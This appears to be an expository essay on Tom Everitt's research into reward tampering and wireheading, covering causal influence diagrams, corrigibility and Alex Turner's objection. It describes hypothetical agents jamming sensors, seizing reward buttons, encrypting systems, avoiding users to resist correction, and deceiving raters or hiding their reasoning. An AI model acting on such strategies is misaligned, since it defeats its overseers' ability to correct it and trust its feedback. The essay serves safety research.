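# Tom Everitt on reward tampering, and how his argument has fared

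## Everitt's first argument, from ideal reward-maximising agents

Tom Everitt researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, at Google DeepMind. He did his doctorate under Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University. According to the seminar biography in Everitt (2022), his thesis was the first devoted entirely to AGI safety.

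Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of getting a machine to do a task by scoring what it does. The machine, or agent, takes an action, receives an observation and a number called the reward, and then acts again. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has seen so far, and the usual aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Designers like RL because they don't have to write down how to do the task. They only need a way to score the results, such as a person with a button or a program. In Everitt's papers, an "RL agent" is any agent that optimises this cumulative reward, which is a stronger condition than having been trained with reward.

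Hutter's AIXI is the theoretical limit of such an agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that generates it. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers can use it to study what a reward maximiser would do with unlimited computing power. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes programmers who press a button to reward AIXI whenever it does something they like. AIXI would get at least as much reward by seizing the button as by pleasing them.

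Researchers call it wireheading when an agent takes direct control of its reward signal or its sensors. The word recalls experiments in 1954 in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised the idea in 2011 with the "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard summarises their argument that an RL agent will use the box because it gets a constant reward of 1 inside and expects less than 1 on average outside. Hibbard adds that their arguments are not complete proofs.

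### Learning a utility function from reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, start with a chess-playing agent that gets reward 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable agent tries to win, but they argue that a sufficiently intelligent one works out that it can alter its sensors to always report 1, after which its reward no longer depends on the game.

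Their model separates the intended reward from the observed reward, which ordinary RL treats as the same. The agent's action leads to a state of the world, s. A judge looks at the state and issues the intended reward according to the true utility function, which gives each state a number for how good it is. A "self-delusion function", which is itself part of the state, then turns the intended reward into the observed reward r, the number that reaches the agent. This function leaves the reward unchanged when the sensors work properly, but if they are jammed, it returns 1 whatever the judge issued.

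Write B(s|a) for the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r|s) for its probability of observing reward r in that state. The RL agent picks the action with the highest value of

V_RL(a) = Σ B(s|a) · B(r|s) · r, summed over states and rewards.

The alternative is Hibbard's utility agent, which has a utility function u built in and maximises

V_u(a) = Σ B(s|a) · u(s), summed over states.

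In the first formula, an action's value depends on r. Jamming the sensors makes B(1|s) close to 1, so the action's value is close to 1, the maximum for any game, however strong the opponent is. The second formula does not contain r. Jamming the sensors doesn't move the pieces, so it adds no value unless the utility function values the state of the sensors themselves. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point conceptually. It says that an advanced RL agent would work against any strategy its designers might use to prevent wireheading, but that the problem vanishes for agents that apply a utility function to what they observe.

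Someone has to write a utility agent's utility function, u. This is difficult for a goal like making people happy, and harder when u must take as input the agent's internal representation of the world, because designers cannot read that representation in a neural network. Everitt and Hutter therefore propose value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. The agent starts with a prior C(u) over candidate functions. When it observes reward r in state s, it discards every candidate that does not assign r to s, and it evaluates actions by their expected utility under its updated beliefs.

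On its own this achieves nothing. After the agent observes r, every surviving candidate assigns r to the state, so expected utility equals observed reward and the new value function collapses into V_RL. What does the work is a constraint on actions. The agent may take an action only if, in every state that might follow, and for every possible reward,

B(r|s) = C(r|s).

The left side is the probability the agent assigns to its sensors reporting a given number. The right side is the probability, given its beliefs about utility, that the state's true utility is that number. For accurate sensors the two are equal by assumption. For a jammed sensor they can differ, because the agent is certain that it will see a 1 but gives perhaps only a one-third probability to the utility functions that assign the state a 1. Designers only have to query these two probabilities, without listing the actions that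 count as wireheading or finding the agent's beliefs about its sensors inside a network.

Under the constraint, the agent's expected belief about utility after an action equals its belief before the action, and its value function reduces to Σ B(s|a) · C(u) · u(s). The observed reward no longer appears in the function, as with a utility agent. The agent can still learn, because the reward it actually receives changes its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. The self-deluding agent is like someone who looks into the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

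The chess agent can bring about a neutral position or a loss, and it can set its sensors as it likes. It has two candidate utility functions, both of which give 0 to the neutral position. The correct one has probability 2/3 and gives −1 to a loss, while the other has probability 1/3 and gives +1. Without the constraint, the agent does best by manipulating its evidence to favour the function that is easier to satisfy. It loses the game and jams the sensor at 1. Only the second function fits a reward of 1 in a lost position, so the agent becomes certain of that function and the action is worth 1, compared with 0 for honest play towards the neutral position.

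The constraint rules out that move, because the sensor would report 1 with certainty and C gives 1 a probability of only 1/3. The neutral position is still worth 0, and losing is worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so the agent avoids losing. The constraint still allows some delusions. In the neutral position, a sensor jammed at 0 passes the test because both functions give 0 there, but the agent gains nothing by jamming it.

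Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy model with 20 states, in which the RL agent always chose a state whose sensors reported the maximum reward, while the constrained agent stayed within the permitted actions. They call their results a tentative starting point. The theory has two large gaps: it covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it needs a prior C that agrees with B wherever the sensors are accurate. They sketch a way to derive such a prior from B by solving linear equations, given a few states where the designers know the sensors are accurate, but they leave open what happens when no prior over the chosen candidates fits.

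Longer sequences add a further problem, because an agent that simply maximised its current best guess at each step would have reason to block its own learning so that its later selves kept the same goal. A companion paper by Everitt, Daniel Filan and others, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), analyses agents that can rewrite their goals. A "hedonistic" agent, which scores the future using the utility function it will have at that time, does best by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum score.

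### When the reward channel is corrupt

The 2016 construction assumes that observed and intended reward agree unless the agent deliberately deludes itself, but a faulty sensor can make them differ by accident. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it maximum reward. They treat this case together with deliberate wireheading and with a real boat-racing agent, trained by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. The boat is an example of specification gaming, in which an agent gets high reward in an unintended way without interfering with the scoring. The formalism does not distinguish this from tampering, because it represents all three cases as a difference between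 observed and intended reward.

The paper models an RL task in the standard way, as a Markov decision process with states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each state. It adds a corruption function that turns each state's intended reward (which the paper calls "true") into the observed reward. It measures failure by regret, which is how much less intended reward an agent gets than it would have if it had known its environment from the start.

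Suppose first that the designers can rule nothing out, so any intended rewards may occur with any corruption. A No Free Lunch theorem then shows that every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the worst policy's. The proof pairs each world with another in which every state's intended reward is 1 minus its old value and the corruption flips it back, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. Over t steps, its intended rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. If the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, the cake reward may be the corrupt one. Everitt and his co-authors do not find this result surprising, since a reward channel that can be corrupted in any way carries no information about the intended rewards.

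The second negative result is more troubling because it holds under generous assumptions. The designers can guarantee that some states are not corrupt and put an upper limit on how many of the others are. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are plentiful. The paper compares two Bayesian agents, one that maximises observed reward and another that maximises expected intended reward, using what it observes only as evidence. In some classes of environments that meet all these conditions, both agents can fall short by 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, where n is the number of states without the designers' guarantee. With ten such states, the shortfall is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

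The first agent fails because it seeks out the corrupt state. The second doesn't have enough data to identify the best state. After visiting every state, it settles in the one that looks best under its prior. But its observations also fit another world, in which that state is nearly worthless and the best state gives a low observed reward. More visits would not help the agent distinguish the two worlds. This counts against value reinforcement learning too, since an agent with no motive to tamper can still be wrong about what its designers meant. However, the theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how often real environments would cause this failure.

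One solution is decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn the reward of another. In ordinary RL, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing contradicts a corrupt state that reports a high reward. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt. If both report that the first is worth 0 and the second 1, the report must be right, because both would have to be corrupt for it to be false. An ordinary RL agent that sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second can exclude only one of the four possible combinations of true rewards. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, average regret goes to zero as long as the agent can check each reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where it can rely on the majority.

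Everitt and colleagues judge that careful evaluations people make back in the laboratory can meet this condition, and so can stories that convey human values. Inferring a person's goals from their behaviour is a borderline case, because the agent sees that behaviour only from its own position.

The other approach keeps ordinary reward but weakens the optimisation. It uses a quantilising agent, an idea the paper takes from Jessica Taylor. The agent explores every state, collects those whose observed reward is above a threshold δ, and picks one of them at random. A maximiser chooses a corrupt state if that state has the highest observed reward, whereas a quantiliser's chance of choosing one is the proportion of corrupt states among those above the threshold. With a suitable threshold, and under the generous assumptions above, the quantiliser's regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/N))², where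 N is the number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06.

The team tested this on a small gridworld. Goal tiles had an intended reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had an intended reward of 0. Empty tiles gave a reward of 0.1. The team compared quantilisers with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and with a version of Q-learning that chooses more randomly (softmax). Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. With four goal tiles, Q-learning observed an average reward of 0.924 but earned an intended reward of 0.0092. The quantilisers observed about the same reward, 0.92 to 0.93, but earned an intended reward of 0.67 to 0.77.

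| Average intended reward | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The three thresholds should make little difference, since no tile pays between 0.1 and 0.9. An even draw among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile would average 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 for one, two and four goals. The results for two and four goals are close to those figures, but the results for one goal are lower, in one setting by a factor of nine. Individual runs also varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.32 to 0.39 with four goals), as expected of an agent that commits to one tile and stays there. So quantilisation helps when good options outnumber corrupt ones,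 and the designers need some reason to believe that they do.

### The Bayesian agent as a causal graph

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) kept the ideal agent but drew it and its reward process as a causal graph. Nodes stand for the state, the observation, the reward function, the reward and, in some versions, the human supervisor, and arrows show what influences what. For each node, they asked whether it could be wrong from the outset and whether the agent's actions could change it. In one scenario, an automated system administrator is monitoring a suspicious process when it finds a variable in memory that tracks its own reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable, then encrypts the whole system so that nobody can lower it again. On the graph, this is an arrow from action to reward that bypasses the task. A year later,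 Everitt and Hutter replaced the report with a paper built on causal influence diagrams, which add the agent's decisions and objective to such a graph.

This work is less about AIXI than it may seem. The 2018 report takes its agent from Hutter's theory. The agent remembers its whole history and assigns probabilities to the environments in a countable class. That class can include every computable environment, as AIXI's does, but it doesn't have to. AIXI itself appears as an example of an agent that plans with an explicit model. The 2016 paper leaves open the question of priors like AIXI's, and the 2017 theorems apply to tasks with finitely many states. The No Free Lunch result covers any policy, and Q-learning, unlike AIXI, is not a Bayesian method.

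The closest thing to an experiment on AIXI is a demonstration in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis from Hutter's university. A Bayesian agent with far fewer hypotheses than AIXI searches a maze for a reward dispenser. When a tile that rewrites the agent's percepts comes within its six-step planning range, the agent goes straight to the tile, and every action after that gives it the maximum reward.

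Everitt and Hutter extend their argument from ideal agents to real ones with the premise that "any intelligent agent has an incentive to better approximate the Bayesian ideal", so agents should converge on it as they grow more intelligent. They cite Leonard Savage, whose axioms tie consistent choice to expected utility, and Stephen Omohundro, who argued that self-improving systems will tend to repair their own irrationality. On this view, an agent with muddled beliefs does worse by its own standards, and a clever enough one will notice and fix them. For present systems, Everitt and Hutter draw only a loose analogy between a neural network's possible settings and a set of hypotheses, and they warn against reading too much into Bayesian results for practical agents.

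Even as a claim about future systems, the premise has two weaknesses. The word "any" is too strong, because the report itself describes agents that plan as though their policy will never change, and says they will not strive to improve themselves. The larger problem is that Bayesian reasoning can serve any utility function equally well, so a chess program that became perfectly Bayesian might pursue reward or checkmate. The report makes reward the objective by defining the RL agent's utility as a discounted sum of rewards, but greater intelligence does not give an agent that objective. Alex Turner's later objection depends on a separate question, which is whether training on reward produces an agent that aims at reward.

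## Everitt's causal analysis of when tampering pays and how to prevent it

Until 2018, most research on tampering relied on philosophical arguments or on mathematical models each built for one problem. Everitt's causal graphs of 2018 were a first attempt at a single method for all of these problems, but they still needed separate theorems. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) sought such a method in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*. A reader can often find the incentives in a causal influence diagram just by tracing arrows.

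In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) applied the diagrams to every kind of tampering they knew of. The journal *Synthese* published a version in 2021. Everitt's research network, the Causal Incentives Working Group, names Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as additional authors of that version in its publication list.

### How to read the diagrams

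A causal influence diagram has square nodes for the agent's decisions, diamond nodes for what the agent tries to maximise, and round nodes for everything else. A solid arrow means one variable can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision means the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. In an ordinary RL task, the first action A₁ affects the next state S₂, which determines the reward R₂, so the diagram contains the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂.

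An instrumental goal is an event that the agent can cause and that raises its observed reward. In a causal diagram, one variable can affect another only if a directed path runs from the first to the second. So influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if a directed path runs from a decision through X to a reward. If the diagram is correct and has no such path, the agent gains nothing by influencing X, however capable it becomes.

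A causal diagram can prove that an agent has no instrumental goal to change a variable, but it can't prove that the agent has one. An arrow shows that one variable can affect another, but not how strongly or in which direction. Suppose a reward function already gives every state the maximum reward. It still lies on a path from the agent's actions to its reward, yet the agent would gain nothing by changing it. Everitt and Hutter therefore write only that a standard RL agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper.

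If every path from X to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, X can help the agent only as information. The agent may then have a reason to make X more informative, but it has no reason to push X towards a particular value.

### Tampering and specification gaming

Everitt and Hutter represent tampering on a diagram by treating the reward function as a part of the world that can change. They write Θₜ for the function in use at step t and Θ* for the intended one, so the observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ) and the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*). Because the agent's actions can affect Θ₂, the diagram has a second route to reward, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, which bypasses the task. Designers could try to block this route by encrypting or isolating the reward function, but Everitt and Hutter expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. They therefore look for objectives that give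 the agent no reason to tamper.

In reward-function tampering, the agent inappropriately changes the program that computes reward or the feedback that trains it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter about the 2019 paper, gives the example of a bug in some Super Mario games. The right sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code, which could in principle redefine the score. To define which changes are inappropriate, the designers have to specify which part of the world is the reward function and under what conditions it is supposed to change.

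In input tampering, the reward function stays the same but receives false information. A self-driving car might stop driving after discovering a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. Here too, the designers have to decide which ways of changing the input count as tampering, since a robot that turns its head also changes what its camera shows.

Specification gaming, as in the boat race, changes neither the reward function nor its inputs. It is closely related to input tampering, which Everitt and Hutter class as a special kind of gaming because the agent fools an intact reward function. But an agent can also game a reward function without tampering, by going to a state that the function overvalues.

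### Judging plans by the current reward function

The running example is a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. At each step the observed reward is

Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area),

where each parameter is either 1 or −1. Each parameter has a tile in the grid, and the agent flips the parameter by stepping on its tile. If the agent visits the user's tile, both parameters take their intended values, 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start they are the wrong way round, so the agent gets reward for rocks. The designers' conditions are that the agent must not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

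The grid has one diamond and two rocks. An optimal standard RL agent sets both parameters to 1 and collects all three in the goal area. It would then observe a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward would be 1 − 2 = −1.

The first remedy changes one subscript in the agent's objective. At step k, a standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, so it scores each future state with the reward function it will have by then. A "current-RF" agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so it scores them all with the function it has at step k. It cannot affect Θₖ, which was in place before it acted. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this rule in 2007 for Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

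But if the reward function later changes, the agent's behaviour will too. It might push rocks into the goal area and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and Hutter call this time-inconsistency (TI) and distinguish agents by whether they take it into account when planning.

A TI-considering agent foresees that a new reward function would change its later actions. Its diagram contains the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, so it may have reason to protect its current function, as Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008. In the gridworld, it avoids the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. This breaks the condition about walking around the user, even though the agent has not rewritten anything. With both rocks in the goal area, the intended reward is −2, worse than the standard agent's result.

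A TI-ignoring agent plans as though its present reward function would govern all its future actions. This removes the path through Θ₂ from its objective, so the agent has no reason to resist correction. It sets out to gather rocks and reaches the user on its way. The parameters change, and the agent replans with the corrected function and gathers the diamond as intended. But it also has no reason to seek the user out, so if the user had stood in a distant corner, it would have carried on collecting rocks.

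The 2019 version of the paper calls this tolerance of correction weak corrigibility. A strongly corrigible agent would also repair a broken channel to the user and avoid changes that the user might later object to but could not easily reverse, such as building helper agents that nobody can switch off.

Q-learning values an action as if the best actions will follow, so it may be naturally TI-ignoring. SARSA, a related algorithm, learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, and some variants may be TI-considering. In a small test on an earlier version of the gridworld, Everitt and colleagues found that a current-RF agent observed less reward than a standard one but did much better at collecting diamonds.

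### Three assumptions

The guarantees for current-RF agents depend on three assumptions, each corresponding to an arrow missing from the diagram. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

The function must also be uninformative about how the world will develop. Otherwise a TI-considering agent might modify it to learn something useful from the user's reaction. TI-ignoring agents do not need this assumption, since they plan as though they will never look at future reward functions.

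Finally, the function must be state-based, meaning it scores states of the world and not the reward function in force at the time. A function that rewarded the agent for having a reward function that gives higher rewards tomorrow would give the agent a reason to install one.

Everitt and Hutter accept that in many settings these conditions will not fully hold, but they argue that designers who know the assumptions can at least judge each case and its likely consequences. This is weaker than a guarantee for agents of any intelligence, because a highly capable agent might make its own reward function visible to others, or learn from a user's reaction in ways its designers did not foresee.

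### Learning what the user intended

A direct learner does not use an implemented reward function. It treats the intended function Θ* as an unknown fact and the user's input as evidence about it, much as the 2016 value reinforcement learner treated reward. The agent cannot change Θ*, and the user's input affects reward only through the agent's later decisions. Under matching versions of the three assumptions, the agent can therefore gain from influencing the input only by making it more informative.

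In the gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user's updates goes to the user first and then pursues the right objective. It goes there because it counts what it would learn along the way as part of a plan's value. A programmer could easily get this wrong by having the agent score its plans with its current best guess of Θ*, which would produce a TI-ignoring agent instead.

The drawback is that designers must specify how the user's input depends on the intended reward, because the agent never observes Θ* and so cannot learn this relationship from data. Designers could assume that users pursue the task more or less rationally, but that assumption does not hold for input that the agent has corrupted. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Seeking better information can also be dangerous in itself, for example if the agent forcibly interrogates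 the user.

A counterfactual agent does not need its designer to specify this relationship. It predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then maximises that function in the real world. Suppose the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user updates the parameters can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Its real actions cannot change what would have happened under the safe policy.

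This works only if the user's updates have stable causes that the agent can learn and that operate the same way in both worlds. The calculation can take a lot of computation, as it can for a direct learner. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. This is a serious drawback when the correction responds to something the agent has just done.

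Everitt and Hutter suggest making such an agent TI-ignoring with respect to changes in its learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent will have no reason to prevent this.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

Even an agent with the right reward function may feed it false information. In a second gridworld, the agent's observations, which its reward function also uses, cover only the four tiles to its upper right. The agent can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to this view, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. The most rewarding strategy is to cover all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area. An agent that needs the camera to find its way has some reason not to block it, but it would have no such reason if the reward function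 used a separate camera.

In principle, a reward function that takes the agent's full history as input could solve the problem by rewarding only the correct sequence of moves. In this grid, that sequence would be one step up, then steps to the right, then a stop. Designers who could write such a function would usually find it easier to program the moves directly.

A more useful idea, from Hibbard, is to give the reward function the agent's beliefs about the world as input instead of its raw observations. An agent that covers its lens with fake diamonds can still keep track of the real ones. It has a reason to do so if it learns by predicting future observations, since the lens may become clear again. It then gets no reward for the fakes, provided the reward function interprets its beliefs correctly.

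That condition is hard to meet because a new predictive model may represent the same belief differently. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the old format would then encourage the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent may therefore try to preserve its predictive model, but a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to if the model is private and the reward function is fixed. The observations must also sometimes reveal progress on the task, or the agent's beliefs will not track it.

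Designers cannot read a neural network's representations, which is a problem for belief-based rewards as well as for utility agents. In 2021, Everitt and his coauthors answered only that a stable relationship between states and beliefs makes the beliefs interpretable "at least in principle".

### From a flaw in RL to a problem of design

Everitt's position on RL became more favourable over these years. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter wrote that RL was "not a good control mechanism for generally intelligent agents" because of wireheading, and they presented value reinforcement learning as an alternative. By 2021, they had at least one design principle against each kind of tampering, and they concluded that combining these principles could remove the instrumental goal to tamper under reasonable assumptions. They left the development of practical algorithms from these principles to later work.

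The two positions are closer than the quotations suggest, because the 2016 paper already offered a remedy, and the TI-considering agent is the "realistic" agent of its companion paper under a new name. The diagrams added a common way to compare the remedies and state what each one assumes. They also made it possible to present the remedies as changes to RL's objective rather than as a replacement for RL.

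The hardest part of the 2016 problem remains, because somebody still has to specify a good reward function, and an agent with no reason to change a bad one will pursue it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger, Everitt and colleagues considered whether designers could prevent gaming by learning the reward function from human feedback, and called this "arguably one of the biggest open questions" for the approach.

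Everitt's later work gives more attention to that feedback. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, a 2023 post, Ward, Everitt and colleagues discuss systems that learn from people's ratings, such as language models and content recommenders. A person may approve a summary that sounds credible but misses the main points, and a recommender may get more "likes" by making its users emotional. People have to see the system's behaviour before rating it, so their preferences lie on a path from behaviour to reward, even in a single interaction.

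The post applies the path test to several popular safeguards. A helper system that advises the human rater may make deception harder, but the path remains, and the system being trained now has an incentive to deceive the helper too. Tools that let the rater inspect the system's internal reasoning have the same weakness, because the system may benefit from obscuring that reasoning. If the system is penalized for changing a user's preferences, it may try to stop the user from developing new interests.

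Ward and colleagues also describe path-specific objectives, which exclude optimisation along any path through the user's preferences. An agent with such an objective tries neither to change the preferences nor to hold them fixed. It can still change them by accident, so this approach does not prevent echo chambers. In the post, they count manipulated feedback as a form of reward misspecification, and so do not keep the earlier work's sharp distinction between tampering and gaming.

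Everitt does not rank tampering above other risks from AGI in any of these works. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists shortcuts to reward among several challenges for RL. The 2023 post calls reward hacking "one of the core challenges", but that term covers much more than tampering.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the clearest ranking in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper with 30 authors, including Everitt as a core contributor. They describe deceptive alignment as "the risk we are most concerned about". They mean a system that knowingly pursues a long-term goal its designers do not want, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. In their account of misalignment, tampering appears only as an example of specification gaming combined with a goal that generalises badly from training.

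In the tampering paper, Everitt and Hutter consider only outer alignment, the question of whether an agent that really pursued the objective its designers set would do what they want. They leave out inner alignment, the question of whether training produces an agent that pursues that objective, and assume in their diagrams that it does.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, defend this assumption as a way to predict behaviour. They concede that an agent's utility is "a kind of fiction", most obviously when a system no longer receives reward after training, but argue that the system still acts as if it were optimising the reward function from its training. The incentives in the diagram would therefore still predict what it will do. Whether real systems behave this way is an empirical question.

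## Alex Turner's objection that trained agents do not aim at reward

Alex Turner is an alignment researcher who wrote his doctorate on RL theory. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that training a system with reward will probably not produce a system that aims at reward. A standard textbook describes RL as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner says he still believed this description after his doctorate, and he credits conversations with the researcher Quintin Pope for changing his mind.

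He calls a system a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A person who would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself, if they could have only one, is making the same kind of choice. The definition covers only a system's choices, so a system can meet it without planning or representing reward internally. Everitt's 2019 defence, that a trained system acts as if it were optimising its reward function, therefore doesn't settle the dispute. A trained system that acts like the standard RL agent in Everitt's diagrams will choose reward over the task when it can't have both, and Turner expects that trained systems usually won't.

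### What reward does during training

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network's parameters directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. In the simplest of these, REINFORCE, the network takes action a in situation s, and the algorithm then changes the parameters θ by

α · G · ∇ log π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability the network gave to that action, and the gradient ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more probable. G is the total reward that followed, and α is a small constant that sets the step size. Reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier that determines how far the parameters move. The network doesn't need to receive the number as an input or predict it.

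Turner illustrates the consequence with a person eating pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which then identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. Most of those thoughts were about the friends, the nearby pizza shop, or getting out a wallet. Few if any were about reward, so the person comes to like pizza and evenings with friends. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would be strengthened too, and the person would become a little more like a reward optimizer. Turner accepts that this can happen, but sees no reason to expect it to be the main result.

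In November 2022 Turner corrected part of this account. He had written that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but now said this is not true in general. In the revised version, reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and this shapes the network's computations over time. The correction matters because training can also create new computations, as when an image classifier develops from random parameters.

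His other main example is a robot that puts trash in a can while a person presses a reward button, which Turner calls a "cognition-updater" to avoid the associations of the word "reward". Suppose the robot eventually learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has made it value that. A robot that wants trash in the can also has a reason to leave the button alone, because it can foresee that pressing the button would make it stop caring about trash.

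This robot resembles Everitt's TI-considering agent, which avoided the user to protect its current reward function. Pope says in a footnote to the essay that an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent changes to its values that it would not endorse. So even if Turner is right about reward, a trained system could still have a motive to interfere with the reward process.

### Why selection and convergence do not settle it

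Turner argues that agents need not aim at reward even though training selects for systems that get a lot of it. Evolution, he answers, selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly don't aim at it. He also points out that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects just as strongly, so something else has to determine which of these the agent comes to aim at.

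RL theory does contain theorems showing that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that if those theorems applied to people, everyone would end up travelling across the world for cocaine. The guarantees depend on the agent trying everything often enough, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. This helps explain why Q-learning did so badly in Everitt's 2017 gridworld, which was small enough for the agent to visit the corrupt tile often enough to learn the tile's value.

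The argument therefore depends on the robot not finding the button too early. If it hits the button by accident while exploring, training will make it more likely to do so again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. This is a substantial condition, and it means that preventing tampering still depends partly on how well the designers secure the button.

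Turner also expects intelligent systems to value reward to some degree, as a secondary motive. He suspects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. A reward optimizer in his example would choose the same, though he says he does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals.

### Where the objection meets Everitt's argument

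Turner's objection does not refute Everitt's theorems, because Everitt defines an RL agent as one that optimises reward and then asks what such an agent would do. Turner does not dispute the answer. He wrote in his essay that AIXI would kill its operators and wirehead forever, unless its reward function were something like a constant. In a later comment, he wrote that a system optimises reward if most of its optimisation comes from explicit search on a reward criterion, and gave AIXI as his example.

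Turner denies that AIXI is the limit of any real intelligence trained with RL. This contradicts the premise that agents approach the Bayesian ideal as they grow more intelligent, which Everitt and Hutter used in 2018 to extend their results to real agents. Turner's robot could fully meet that premise. As its beliefs and plans improved, it would get better at collecting trash and at foreseeing what the button would do to it, so it would have a stronger reason to stay away from the button.

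Everitt and Hutter also treat the behaviour of an optimal policy as a good guide to what an agent will strive towards. This is true of AIXI by construction, but it is true of a trained network only if training gets close to the optimum even in situations that rarely or never came up, such as an opportunity to rewrite the reward function. Turner's points about exploration count directly against this condition.

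Some of the disagreement comes from the word "agent". When Everitt and colleagues write that RL agents "are designed to maximize reward", they correctly describe what designers build the algorithm to do. One commenter on Turner's essay recommended distinguishing what the RL algorithm optimises from what the resulting policy optimises, and predicted that most RL researchers would then give sensible answers. The distinction matters for Everitt's remedies. A current-RF objective removes the motive to tamper from an agent that pursues it, but if designers only use the objective to compute rewards in training, the system may end up pursuing something else. Turner recommends giving up the search for objectives that are safe to maximise and asking instead what kind of thinking a given course of rewards will produce.

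Everitt does not appear to have published a reply to Turner. The closest is a 2023 post on reward hacking by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, which came out a year after Turner's essay and does not mention it. They still infer incentives from the path between a system's behaviour and its feedback, but they also include a test that connects training to the finished system. If the human rater had rewarded different behaviour, training would have produced different parameters, so they draw an arrow from the feedback policy to the network's internals. Turner would agree with that arrow, but it does not show what the resulting network aims at.

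Ward and colleagues promised that their next post would cover misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues the wrong goal even though its rewards were correct. That topic is much closer to Turner's subject, but the post never appeared. When a reader asked about it, a team member said it had been delayed and would draw largely on *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, a paper about what capable agents must know about the world.

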